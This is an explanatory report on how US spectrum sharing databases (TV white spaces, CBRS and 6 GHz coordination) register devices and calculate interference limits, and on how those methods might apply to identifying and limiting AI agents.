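# Spectrum sharing databases as a model for limiting AI agents

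## Adaptive radios, shared bands and AI agents

Spectrum sharing databases are online services that send radio devices the frequencies and power limits that apply at a given place. Each device then picks its own channel and power within those limits. In the United States, these services let newcomers into bands where television stations, naval radars and other incumbents hold prior rights. The regulator can admit equipment without knowing in advance exactly what that equipment will do. Anyone who deploys an AI agent is in a comparable position. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, services or other agents. The idea common to both cases can be called an external envelope, which is a set of limits imposed and enforced from outside an adaptive system that leaves it free to choose within them.

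### Interference and the exclusive band

A radio receiver takes in energy from every transmitter on its frequency whose signal reaches it. Interference occurs when an unwanted signal is so strong relative to the wanted one that the receiver can no longer recover the wanted one. A television picture then freezes, or a radar misses its target. The severity depends on the interfering transmitter's power, its distance from the receiver, what lies between them, and the receiver itself. Woyach (2013), in *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio*, points out that a receiver with a poor filter suffers from signals that a better one would reject, so regulators have to decide how much interference counts as harmful and how much a user must tolerate.

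For most of the history of radio, regulators avoided the question by giving each band to one user. Woyach attributes this to the messiness of radio signals, which bounce off buildings, pass through some materials more easily than others, change with the state of the ionosphere and spill over the edges of their assigned frequencies. While spectrum was plentiful, the sensible response was to divide it into blocks by frequency, place and time, leave empty margins around them, and assign each block to a single holder for years. Enforcement then took little effort. The regulator tested a device once, before sale, to check that it stayed within its block, and dealt with the occasional offender by letter or fine.

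Spectrum allocations were wasteful because each had to be large enough for its holder's busiest hour. Woyach cites an estimate that on average only 5 percent of usable spectrum was in use at any given place and time. Allocations were nonetheless scarce, and the last available one, at 700 MHz, had sold for about $20 billion in 2008. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) still attributes the scarcity partly to the legal rights that determine who may transmit, along with limits of bandwidth, interference and network design.

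In television, for example, spectrum was wasted because two full-power stations on the same channel must be far apart, which leaves the channel unused between them. A much weaker transmitter could use it there without interfering with either station. Nekovee's *Impact of Cognitive Radio on Future Management of Spectrum*, written around the time of the switch to digital television, reports estimates of these "white spaces" for two American cities. A device with a range of up to 10 km would have about 50 free channels (300 MHz) in Buffalo and at most four (24 MHz) in New York.

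### Radios that choose for themselves

The gaps differ so much from place to place that a radio has to adapt to use them. Engineers call a radio that does this a cognitive radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, defines it as one that can change how it transmits based on interaction with its surroundings. The FCC credits the term to Joseph Mitola, whose 2000 dissertation calls cognitive radio an "integrated agent architecture" in its title, so the link with software agents is older than today's AI. Nekovee's stricter definition requires some form of learning. It excludes an ordinary Wi-Fi device, which only follows a fixed routine of listening before it transmits. By that standard, much of the equipment in today's sharing schemes is only modestly adaptive, which matters when comparing it with AI agents.

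To certify radios whose behaviour is not fixed in advance, the FCC began by trying to control their software. FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) created a new class of equipment for radios that software can reconfigure. In 2005 the agency let manufacturers sell radios whose hardware could transmit outside the authorised US bands, provided that software controls kept them inside (FCC 2005). The same proceeding required special certification for radios whose software was expected to be modified by someone other than the manufacturer, because the FCC (2007) reasoned that they posed a higher risk of interference.

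Locking a radio's software does not help much when the right behaviour depends on where the radio is and what is happening around it. Chapin and Lehr describe two obstacles in *Time-Limited Leases For Innovative Radios*. First, even a cheap device can have so many internal states, and transitions between them, that exhaustive testing costs too much. Second, a radio that senses and responds relies on its designer's assumptions about the environment, which are hard to check before large-scale deployment and go out of date as the world changes. A regulator who must grant permanent approval can therefore accept only extremely conservative assumptions, and most of the benefit is lost.

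In Woyach's example, a group of radios listens for a television station, pools its readings and correctly concludes that the station is too far away to matter. The group would still fail certification, because no test can prove that it would stay silent if one building blocked all of its radios from the station's signal. The FCC did allow radios to rely on their own sensing, but only if each could detect a signal of −114 dBm, roughly four millionths of a billionth of a watt. Woyach reports that radios this sensitive can recover almost none of the white space.

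Nekovee lists the methods that the FCC had considered for protecting television: a beacon that announces free channels, a device that finds its position and looks it up in a database, and unaided sensing. The FCC chose the database, and Woyach attributes this to its fit with the way the FCC already established trust. Examiners can check that a database answers simple requests correctly, and they have only a few providers to watch. The radio itself has to pass a much easier test than before, because it must transmit only on the channels the database gives it and does not need to sense its surroundings well.

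Woyach regards the result as a compromise, and it does rule out some harmless uses. An operator that built a network underground, inside metal shielding that lets no signal out, would still break the law by using the frequencies of the television tower overhead. The limits do not depend on what the operator knows about its own installation. Nekovee had hoped for a looser arrangement in the long run, in which radios would negotiate and trade spectrum among themselves on their users' behalf, much as pedestrians avoid one another without lanes or signals, but the three American schemes kept the limits outside the radio.

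### Three sharing schemes

The FCC first authorised white space devices in 2008. Its *Unlicensed White Space Device Operations in the Television Bands* (2023) describes the current procedure. A device determines its location and contacts a white space database, which a private company runs with the FCC's approval. The database sends back a list of available channels and the power allowed on each, and the device selects one. The device must consult the database again at regular intervals. Typical users are small internet providers in rural areas, who value the long reach of television frequencies.

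A television tower is fixed and transmits constantly, so a database can work largely from records. Naval radar is harder because ships move and switch their radars on and off. This was the problem in the 3550 to 3700 MHz band, which the FCC opened in 2015 as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). Early government analysis had called for large zones around the radars where no commercial device could operate. According to the FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Rules with Regard to Commercial Operations* (2015), the agency that manages federal spectrum then proposed shrinking the zones by about 77 percent and using sensors to permit commercial service even inside them. These sensors, called the Environmental Sensing Capability (ESC), report to a Spectrum Access System (SAS), which authorises every CBRS base station. *Sharing Without Daring* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF,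 explains that when the sensors detect the Navy, the SAS removes any commercial users who are in the way.

CBRS ranks its users in three tiers. The current rules are in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), which the government updates continuously.

Incumbents have the highest priority. They are federal users, certain satellite earth stations, and some older wireless broadband operators in the upper 50 MHz of the band. All lower-priority users must avoid causing them harmful interference.

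The next tier is priority access, in which a licence covers one 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years. The FCC auctions licences when applications conflict. A county can have up to seven licences, and one holder may have up to four. The licences protect the holder against interference from the tier below and from other licensees, but they do not guarantee a particular channel, because the SAS assigns channels. The original licences of 2015 covered only a census tract and lasted three years.

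General access lets nearly anyone use any part of the band that higher-tier users leave free. General access users pay nothing for a licence and have no protection from one another.

The FCC argued that combining general access with auctioned protection meant it did not have to guess the demand in each place. General access offers a cheap way in where few people want the band, and an auction decides who gets protection where many do. It is uncertain whether this mixture will last. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that supporters of the band fear disruption from higher power levels or an auction.

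The third scheme, automated frequency coordination, serves Wi-Fi in the 6 GHz band, which the FCC opened to unlicensed devices in 2020. A higher-power access point reports its position and is told which frequencies and power levels it can use without interfering with the fixed microwave links already there. The website Electronic Warfare Hub (2025) lists it and CBRS among the live experiments in handing spectrum management to software.

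### From switching on to transmitting

Suppose a factory's private network has a base station that operates in the general tier. The rules call this a Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device (CBSD). When the owner switches it on, it is not yet allowed to transmit. It must first register with a SAS, giving its location and technical details.

The base station can then send the SAS an inquiry about available frequencies. According to Google Cloud's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device overview*, the SAS returns the usable frequencies at that location, plus other information that helps the device choose. The base station chooses a frequency range and requests a grant, which is permission to use that range up to a stated power. The SAS assesses how the grant would affect protected users, then approves or rejects the request.

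An approved grant only reserves the spectrum. Google Cloud explains in the documentation for its own SAS that the base station must also send regular messages, called heartbeats, to get permission to transmit. The radio turns on after the first successful heartbeat, according to the company's *Validate CBSD interoperability with SAS*, and later heartbeats keep the permission active. The base station gives up the grant when it no longer needs the frequencies.

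A CBSD therefore has less freedom than a white space device, which picks from its list without further approval. The SAS can reject the CBSD's choice, and can later move it to another frequency or lower its power. But the envelope covers only the emission, so the SAS does not control what the factory sends over the link, to which machines or in what order.

### AI agents and what they share

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that can act independently in pursuit of complex goals with limited human oversight, and describes them as having entered the mainstream. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) describes how an agent built on a large language model breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, stores what it learns, and revises its plan as results come in. The agent's principal, the person or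 organisation it acts for, may not have specified any of the steps between the request and the outcome.

Automated systems on the internet, such as trading bots and advertising platforms, had feedback loops and some memory long before language models. Tang and Saadé observe that people could mostly list, at design time, what those systems were allowed to do and how they could fail, but that no one can complete such a list for an agent. They add that the word "agent" also covers more rigid products, in which a programmer has set the steps and the model only carries them out.

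This resembles the difficulty Chapin and Lehr found in testing radios, and it is probably worse. Even a radio with too many internal states to test can only emit some power on some frequency for some time, whereas an agent can produce any message, purchase or command that its tools will accept.

Tang and Saadé describe agents that query databases, call web services, initiate transactions and coordinate work across platforms. This suggests that agents draw on four resources that other people also need. They use computing, since every step of reasoning occupies processors, and they can spend money. They use up the capacity of websites and online services built to serve many customers. They also take the attention of other agents, each of which must use computing, and perhaps its principal's money, to read and answer messages.

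Crowding at a web service most closely resembles radio interference, because many modest loads add up at one point and harm a third party. Spending is less similar, because a radio channel is fully usable again as soon as a transmitter stops, while a spent budget is gone, and the loss falls first on the agent's own principal.

### Limits in place of prediction

Can limits set outside an agent replace detailed knowledge of how it will behave? Searches up to December 2026 found no published work that develops the comparison with spectrum databases at length. The closest, *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026), covers how to turn spectrum rules into automated decisions that leave an auditable trail, but only for radio. This report therefore builds the comparison from separate literatures on spectrum and agents.

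Woyach distinguishes what a device should do, what it can do and what it will do once deployed, and says regulators care most about the last. An external envelope restricts what the device can do, so regulators depend less on predicting what it will do. This works in radio because the harm to a television viewer depends on the power that reaches the set on a given frequency. Restricting a device's power, frequency and location therefore limits the harm, whatever the software decides and whatever the signal carries.

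An agent's computing, spending and number of requests can be capped in a similar way. Other harms depend on content. *The Agent Access Model*, a blog post by Cloudflare, which sells network security, gives the example of an agent with access to a database and an outside connection. The agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before a control designed for human speed has finished sampling. This takes only one read and one transmission, so no reasonable quota would stop it. A limit could prevent it only by governing which data the agent may reach and where it may send them, and someone would have to decide beforehand which combinations are dangerous.

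## How devices and agents identify themselves

The CBRS rules in eCFR require a CBSD registering with a SAS to report its coordinates, antenna height above the ground, power class, requested tier, call sign, radio technology, manufacturer's serial number and user's contact details. It also reports its FCC ID, the number under which the FCC certified that type of equipment. A higher-power station also reports the direction, tilt and width of its antenna's beam.

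The coordinates matter most because the SAS uses them to work out which frequencies are free at the site and how much power is safe there. They must be accurate to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. A CBSD installed without professional help must check its own position and report any movement beyond those limits within 60 seconds. A professional installer may instead measure the position and submit it during registration. The 60-second limit also applies to changes in the other details, such as the contact person or antenna height. Anyone who moves a fixed station must switch it off and register it again before it transmits from the new site.

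The SAS checks a device's FCC ID against the FCC's list of certified equipment and must refuse service if the ID is not valid. A match shows that the FCC approved that model, but does not by itself prove that the device sending the ID is that model. The SAS must also authenticate each CBSD's identity and location, though the rules do not prescribe a method. Beyond that, the rules rely on a requirement that whatever a CBSD reports be true, complete and given in good faith.

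### False entries in the white space databases

Self-reported data had already proved unreliable in the television bands. Fixed white space devices had to register much the same details, and their coordinates could come from either the device or a "professional installer", a term the FCC had left vague. In March 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which represents American radio and television stations, asked the FCC to suspend the databases until their errors were corrected.

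NAB's *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) describes checks of the public registrations on eleven dates, starting in May 2014. NAB's staff looked up the coordinates of odd-looking entries on online maps. At various points, more than a third of the fixed devices had clearly inaccurate locations. One was registered 30 miles from Quito, Ecuador, and another in the Atlantic about 500 miles off Cameroon. Several dozen were registered at the same family home. More than 20 were registered at a large water tower in Peru, Indiana, but all of them were listed at a height of two metres above the ground.

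The other details were no better. Contacts included "John Doe" and "Sue Q. Public", and dozens of entries repeated the sample name that came with the device's software. Among the serial numbers were "Dan" and "test". NAB said that users had falsified or left blank all nine required fields, although its own list of them has only eight. (The current rule, in eCFR's *White space database*, does have nine, including antenna height.)

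NAB's method could catch only entries that looked wrong. It would have missed a user who claimed a plausible address a few miles away to get more channels. It also could not show why an entry was false, and the industry's reply focused on this. According to Telecompetitor's *Wireless Stakeholders Defend Against Alleged TV White Spaces Database Flaws*, the Wireless Innovation Alliance, an industry group, argued that the records were test entries with no radio equipment behind them. The group added that no broadcaster had suffered interference and that most devices found their location by GPS. Google, Microsoft and an association of wireless internet providers also said the entries came from testing, but NAB's *Reply of the National Association of Broadcasters to Oppositions to Its Petition* (2015) criticized their repeated use of "likely" and "may well". Google also called the fictitious names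 and serial numbers "informational only".

Testing probably accounts for some of the entries. Dozens of devices at one address, or under a sample name, look more like test units from a workshop than an attempt to evade the rules. The claim about GPS is much weaker, because the FCC wrote a year later that most fixed devices in operation could not determine their own location. The absence of interference also proved little when the whole country had about 550 registered devices. NAB pointed out that viewers who lose their picture will change the channel rather than search a database for the device responsible.

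The databases had accepted the entries, whatever their origin. The FCC had the database operators delete more than 60 registrations, over a tenth of the total. Two months after its petition, NAB still found a device listed in the middle of Lake Michigan, along with a new "John Doe" entry in a field on the Kansas-Oklahoma border.

### The FCC's remedy

NAB wanted every device to find its own position and the database companies to check contact details. Manufacturers objected that positioning equipment would add about $50 to the cost of devices that then sold for $1,000 to $5,000. By NAB's account, the two sides reached a compromise in mid-2015 with the FCC's help. The FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2016) adopted much of their joint plan as a proposal. It called for built-in positioning and for a database to confirm each contact's e-mail address and telephone number before serving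 the device.

Only the positioning requirement survived. Under the FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2019), a new fixed device has to determine its own coordinates, send them to the database automatically and check them again at least once a day. If its receiver does not work deep inside a building, the device may get its coordinates from an approved external source over a secure connection. The rule, as published by FindLaw, bars users from typing in the coordinates. Installers can still enter the antenna height by hand because GPS measures height less accurately. The FCC let owners keep using older devices because there were few and they were unlikely to cause interference. Next TV's *FCC Resolves White Spaces Issues* called the positioning rule a victory for NAB and a defeat for Microsoft, which had thought it unnecessary.

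The FCC dropped the contact checks because it considered them unduly burdensome. It noted that the database companies already rejected clearly erroneous information, and it worried that waiting for a confirmation could delay service. The earlier rules had been unclear about who was responsible for the data, and the new ones made the device's operator responsible.

The FCC automated the reporting of location, which prevents interference, but relied on operators to be honest about the details that help trace it. This is reasonable for radio because a false name does not put a transmitter on the wrong channel. CBRS has not gone as far, since its rules still let a professional installer supply the coordinates. An outsider would also find it hard to repeat NAB's audit for CBRS. White space registrations were public, but the companies that run a SAS may not disclose an individual station's registration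 to the public unless the registrant agrees.

### Proposals for identifying agents

AI agents have no general register of this kind, but researchers have proposed identifiers that would serve some of the same purposes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests one for each "instance", roughly a single user's continuing session with an AI system. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance, much as a radio has an FCC ID for its model and a serial number for the unit. It would link to the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created.

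The paper also covers cases where it is unclear whether an instance is still the same one. If the underlying model changes, or if a user fine-tunes it (trains it further on chosen data), the system part of the identifier should change too. If a user returns to an earlier point in a session and continues in two directions, each branch gets a new identifier with a link to the original. A saved session that the user reopens keeps its original identifier.

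The scheme's designers acknowledge that it has gaps. A user can break the links by copying the contents of one session into a new one. Someone who runs an agent privately has no company to issue the identifier and would need an easy way to get one. An attacker might attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, unless a cryptographic method ties the identifier to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments. For instance, a payment service might slow down agents without an identifier but should not block them.

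An identifier does not show who is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to car registration. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, for example after an agent has caused harm. Without binding, one person can pose as many people, which is known as a Sybil attack. The paper's example is a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts.

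*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds permissions to the identity. A user issues an agent a signed credential, which lets any service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and what that user has allowed it to do. To book a flight, an agent would not need the user's card number, only permission to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol people already use to let a calendar application read their account, and OpenID Connect, a related protocol for signing in.

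In CBRS the SAS sets the limit, taking other users of the band into account, whereas in South and colleagues' design the agent's own principal sets it. A principal has good reason to cap its own spending but much less reason to cap the load its agent puts on other people's websites, so a credential that carries the principal's limits can supply only part of an external envelope of limits.

### Standards and products in 2026

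Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* (2026) and found that, as of April 2026, there were tools for separate parts of agent identification but no standard that covered all of it. The most mature was SPIFFE, which checks properties of a running program and then gives it a short-lived certificate. HashiCorp had built SPIFFE into Vault, its product for managing passwords and keys. SPIFFE can distinguish thousands of copies of one agent running at the same time, but a valid certificate doesn't show what a copy will do next.

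Delegation was less advanced. OAuth 2.0 handles a single transfer of authority well, such as from a user to an agent, but not a chain of transfers through sub-agents. MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, had added support for a newer version of OAuth but excluded identity by design. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, relied on other protocols to decide identity and permissions. NIST, the US standards institute, had published a concept paper that gave no guidance on implementation.

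Several companies sold products to fill the gaps. Vouched offered "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on banks' checks on their customers, and HUMAN Security helped websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. Otsuka and colleagues found that products in this field used incompatible credentials, so one system might not recognise an agent that another did.

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. A service that receives a shared key cannot identify which agent sent the request, just as a SAS could not distinguish between base stations that all used one serial number.

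*AICID* (2026), a prototype for identifying AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, may be the closest in form to a CBSD register. It gives each system a permanent number and a public page that names its base model, version and human operator, but it does not limit what the system does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still treated infrastructure for identifying agents as a matter for research.

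### Where the match breaks down

Radio registration depends on each base station being one object in one place. Someone could copy a station's serial number, but they would still need a second radio to transmit from a second site. Copying an agent requires no new object, and the copies can run at the same time. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent instance without tying that instance to particular hardware.

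An agent's model can also change while its name stays the same. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. The 60-second rule would suit such changes because the company making them knows about them immediately. It would be harder to apply to a user who fine-tunes a model privately, since outsiders have no equivalent of GPS for checking which model an agent is running.

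Location has no exact counterpart either. In radio, it shows whom a transmitter could harm, and the closest equivalent for an agent is probably the set of services, accounts and data it can reach. The lesson of 2015 does seem to apply here: this reach should be measured where possible, not taken from what the user declares. A gateway, which is a service that an agent's requests must pass through and that can refuse them, could record where the requests go.

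The FCC's decision to leave contact details unchecked would be a poor model for agents, because a cap on an agent's requests or spending can't be tied to a location. The obvious alternative is to tie it to the principal, but a principal who can register under five names can get five allowances. Verifying contact details, which the FCC considered too burdensome for radios, would therefore be one of the most important checks for agents. It would also reduce anonymity, which is hardly a concern with a rural transmitter. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that binding will not suit every use of agents.

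### One principal and twenty sub-agents

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find new suppliers, and the agent starts twenty sub-agents. Fourteen summarise documents the first agent has already collected, five query suppliers' websites on their own, and one orders samples with the shop's money. Which of them should register?

Under the CBRS rules, a phone that connects to a CBSD is an "end user device" and does not register. It can transmit only with the CBSD's authorisation and may not pass service on to other devices. Its power is limited to about 0.2 watts per 10 MHz, compared with 1 watt for the weaker class of CBSD and 50 watts for the stronger. Any device that operates above the end user limit counts as a CBSD. If a CBSD consists of several nodes, the requirements apply to each node, even if they all communicate with the SAS through a single connection. The white space rules have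 an intermediate arrangement in which some portable devices get their channels from another device, which must first send their FCC IDs to the database for checking.

Applying the CBRS rule to the shop would exempt the fourteen sub-agents that only summarise. This is an inference from the radio rule, not a published proposal. These sub-agents work under the first agent's control and have no contact with outsiders, and their computing can count against the first agent's allowance. The other six would each have to register because each affects someone else directly, although the first agent could submit the details for all of them. Including the first agent, there would be seven registrations. Any of the fourteen that later gained web access or started sub-agents of its own would then have to register. Registration would have to be very fast, since a sub-agent may finish its work in less than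 the 60 seconds that a CBSD has to report a change.

Separate registrations could make matters worse if each came with its own allowance. If a supplier's website accepted 100 requests an hour from every registered agent, the five sub-agents could send it 500. Each registration would have to name the first agent and the principal so that the website could count all five together. According to Chan and colleagues, OAuth tokens do not connect a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. A dishonest principal could also conceal the connection by running the sub-agents through different companies. For a similar case, in which an agent spreads scam calls across several companies' systems, Chan and colleagues suggested that the telephone service require identifiers before connecting anyone.

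*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would require a service to validate the whole chain of delegation. It would also forbid any agent to pass on greater permissions than it holds. If the shop's agent had a limit of $500, it could not give a sub-agent a limit of $1,000. But it could start five sub-agents with a limit of $500 each. Together they could spend $2,500, even though no single delegation would break the rule. To prevent this, the agent would have to divide its limit among the sub-agents, or someone would have to keep a running total of what all five spend.

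## Calculating how much each user may do

A Spectrum Access System keeps a similar running total, but of radio power instead of dollars. It predicts how strong each registered base station's signal will be at each protected place nearby, then adds up the predictions for that place. The databases for television and 6 GHz Wi-Fi use simpler methods that don't add signals together. All three schemes start from how much a signal weakens on its way to the protected receiver and how much of it the receiver can tolerate.

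### Decibels, path loss and thresholds

A transmitter may emit 50 watts while a distant receiver picks up a trillionth of a watt. Engineers therefore count in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten and every 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. For absolute powers they use dBm, which means decibels relative to one milliwatt:

P in dBm = 10 log10(P in milliwatts)

One watt is 30 dBm, and −80 dBm is ten trillionths of a watt. Powers on this scale are easy to multiply but awkward to add. For example, two signals of −80 dBm combine to −77 dBm, not −160 dBm.

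Path loss is the number of decibels a signal loses between transmitter and receiver. In empty space it equals 32.4 + 20 log10(d) + 20 log10(f), with the distance d in kilometres and the frequency f in megahertz. At 3600 MHz a signal loses about 104 dB in the first kilometre and another 20 dB with every tenfold increase in distance. The signal from a one-watt (30 dBm) base station therefore falls to −95 dBm after about 12 km of clear air. A hill or a few rows of houses can cause the same loss over a much shorter distance. Most of the work in these schemes goes into estimating the loss from such obstacles.

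A protection threshold is the strongest unwanted signal that the rules allow at a protected receiver. Papadopoulos, Lofquist and colleagues (2023) calculate one for the Hat Creek Radio Observatory in California in *Spectrum Sharing Dynamic Protection Area Neighborhoods for Radio Astronomy*. They start with thermal noise, the faint radio noise that anything warm gives off, at −174 dBm per hertz. Collecting that noise across a 10 MHz channel adds 70 dB, and the receiver's own noise adds 0.43 dB. Losses in the equipment add 4 dB because they weaken the interference too. They then subtract 50 dB because the telescope's dish amplifies what it points at by that much, and another 10 dB to keep the interference at a tenth of the noise. The resulting threshold is about −160 dBm.

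Physics or the equipment determines every term in that sum except the last 10 dB, which is a judgement about how much disturbance an astronomer should accept. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that no documentation explains how the 10 dB figure was agreed, and they call it somewhat arbitrary.

### Fixed distances in the television bands

The white space method avoids most of the calculation. Under eCFR's *§ 15.712 Interference protection requirements*, the database draws a contour around each television station, inside which viewers' reception is protected. For most digital stations, the contour runs where the signal should fall to 41 dBu, a field strength of about 112 microvolts per metre, at half of locations 90 percent of the time. The database then uses a table to find how far outside the contour a white space device on the same channel must stay.

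The distance depends on the device's power and on the height of its antenna above the surrounding land. A fixed device of 40 milliwatts with its antenna below 3 metres must keep 1.3 km away. At 4 watts and 10 to 30 metres the distance is 11.1 km, and at 16 watts and 500 metres or more it is 57.5 km. On the channel next to the station's, the 4-watt device needs only half a kilometre. To protect the station, a device whose power falls between two listed levels must use the longer distance, and one whose position is uncertain by more than 50 metres must add the excess to its distance.

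Some protected users need zones of other shapes. A cable company may use a large antenna to pick up a distant station from well outside the station's contour. If the company has registered the site, the database keeps devices out of a wedge extending 30 degrees either side of the line towards the station, for up to 80 km. For a registered wireless microphone, the database keeps fixed devices of up to 10 watts out of a circle with a one-kilometre radius, but only during the hours the microphone's user has booked.

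The regulator can also use the table to allow more power in exchange for greater distance. In 2020 the FCC raised the maximum power from 10 to 16 watts in areas where at least half the television channels are vacant, and increased the required distances to match.

The table has the advantage that anyone with a map can check its answers. But it gives the same 11.1 km whether a mountain or a lake lies in between. It also ignores the number of devices. Ten devices at the permitted distance cause ten times as much interference as one, even though each complies. This hardly mattered in 2015, when the whole country had only a few hundred devices.

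### One device at a time at 6 GHz

Automated frequency coordination replaces the table with a prediction for each device. The 6 GHz rules in the eCFR require the system to estimate how strong an access point's signal would be at each fixed microwave receiver. The signal must stay at least 6 dB below the receiver's noise, or no more than about a quarter of the noise power.

The rules prescribe a propagation model, a method for estimating path loss, for each range of distances. Up to 30 metres, the system uses the free-space formula. From there to one kilometre, it uses WINNER II, a statistical model with separate settings for cities, suburbs and countryside, along with data on actual buildings where available. Beyond one kilometre, it uses the Irregular Terrain Model, which estimates the effect of hills from a map of ground heights, and adds an allowance for clutter, meaning buildings and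 trees. If there is no data on the local clutter, the system assumes clutter typical of a village centre.

Without building data, the system cannot know whether a wall blocks the path. It then averages the two possibilities:

L = P(clear) × L(clear) + P(blocked) × L(blocked)

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a clear path with a loss of 100 dB and a 70 percent chance of a blocked one with a loss of 125 dB. The formula averages the decibels and gives 117.5 dB. Averaging the received power instead gives a loss of only about 105 dB, because the clear path carries over 300 times as much power as the blocked one. A receiver with a clear view of the access point gets far more interference than the formula predicts, and one behind a wall gets less.

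The access point then receives a power limit for each frequency instead of a yes or no. The highest limit is 36 dBm (4 watts), and the system must be able to set limits as low as 21 dBm (about an eighth of a watt). An access point near a microwave link may therefore still transmit at low power where the white space table would have excluded it.

The test still covers one device at a time. Four access points that each just meet the limit at the same receiver together produce interference equal to the receiver's noise, four times what the rule permits from any one of them. The method relies on such cases being rare, which is plausible for microwave receivers because they pick up signals mainly from a narrow beam.

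### The CBRS sum

CBRS limits aggregate interference, which is the combined power reaching a protected place from all transmitters. The CBRS rules in the eCFR set the limit at an average of −80 dBm per 10 MHz anywhere inside a priority licensee's protected area, measured 1.5 metres above the ground.

If N base stations each arrive at −95 dBm, their total is:

−95 + 10 log10(N) dBm

Each station contributes 0.316 picowatts towards a limit of 10 picowatts (−80 dBm). Thirty-one stations therefore comply, with a total of −80.09 dBm, but adding one more would raise the total to −79.95 dBm and exceed the limit. A station whose signal arrives at −85 dBm uses as much of the limit as ten of these stations.

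The 32nd station does nothing that the first did not do. Whether it may transmit depends on its neighbours, so testing the device alone could not settle the question.

The SAS also uses a prediction to set the protected area. It draws a line around each of the licensee's base stations where it predicts the station's signal will have dropped to −96 dBm per 10 MHz, though the licensee may claim a smaller area. At that line, the permitted interference is 16 dB (about 40 times) stronger than the licensee's own signal, so the protection mostly benefits customers close to the base station. Licensees can agree on a different interference limit among themselves and tell the SAS.

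Satellite earth stations get far stricter protection because they receive very faint signals. All base stations on the same frequencies within 150 km may together produce no more than −129 dBm per megahertz. The priority limit, converted to the same bandwidth, is −90 dBm. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the SAS calculates the earth station's figure after accounting for a standard dish and filter. A separate limit of −60 dBm applies to the total from all base stations within 40 km, to keep strong signals on other frequencies from overloading the receiver. An earth station's owner may agree to accept more interference.

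### Dividing the allowance

Several companies run SASs, and each knows only its own customers, but the sum has to include every company's customers. The *Coordinated Periodic Activities Policy* (2018) from WInnForum, the industry body that writes technical standards for CBRS, sets out how they manage this. Every 24 hours, at an agreed time, each SAS makes a complete record of its active base stations, their grants and the areas it protects. The SASs then download one another's records and update their copies of the outside databases.

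Next, the SASs remove the grants of any base station that holds grants from two SASs at once or is inside a zone where its frequencies are closed. Then every SAS separately runs the same calculation, called the Iterative Allocation Process, on the same data.

The process starts from equal shares. Suppose ten base stations affect one point where the allowance is 10 picowatts, so that each may contribute 1 picowatt. Signals from six of them arrive at −95 dBm, which is only 0.316 picowatts each. Those six keep their full power, and the process divides their unused allowance among the other four, which gives each of the four about 2.03 picowatts. At the power they requested, the four would each deliver 5 picowatts, so the process lowers their power one decibel at a time until they fit within their shares. This takes 4 dB and brings the total to 9.9 picowatts. Network engineers call this kind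 of division max-min fairness, because no station's share is reduced to give more to a station that already has a larger one. A station that affects several protected points has to meet the strictest of their limits.

A SAS that must reduce a station's power ends the old grant and sends new terms in its reply to the station's next heartbeat. Five minutes after the changeover, each SAS may start approving new grants from its own part of the remaining margin. *zkSAS* (Purbasha, Alom and colleagues, 2026) says that SAS administrators may run proprietary algorithms as long as the results are substantively similar to those of the standard process.

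The calculation counts each station at the highest power its grant allows, even if it is idle most of the night. This is safe but wasteful, and it caused much of the trouble with radar.

An operator whose power has just dropped by 4 dB also has little way to check the sum, because its neighbours' details are confidential. Purbasha and colleagues propose that the SAS publish a zero-knowledge proof, which certifies cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would show that a set of channel assignments keeps every total below its threshold. It takes longer to produce as the number of users grows, but the time needed to check it stays about the same. The proof would expose a SAS that broke its own limits, but not a bad prediction of path loss, because the predicted signal strengths are among its inputs.

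### Who has to leave when radar appears

The sum is the same for naval radar, but the remedy is different because the radar is not always present. Dynamic protection areas cover the coast and certain inland sites, and their limits apply only while a radar is using them. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) describes how sensors activate the areas along the coast. Military test ranges book their time through an online calendar. Eleven ground radars just below the band have permanent protection.

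Each night the SAS prepares a move list for every area, naming the base stations that would have to stop transmitting if a radar appeared there. It ranks all stations within a set distance, called the neighbourhood, by how strong their signals would be at the radar. It then adds stations to the list, strongest first, until the combined signal from the rest is below the threshold. When a radar appears, the SAS must suspend the listed stations within five minutes, while the others can keep transmitting.

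Removing the stations that cause the most interference first keeps the most stations on the air. If one station causes as much interference as ten others combined, removing it allows the other ten to keep transmitting. This method is harder on operators who built closest to the coast, because their stations will be on the removal list every time.

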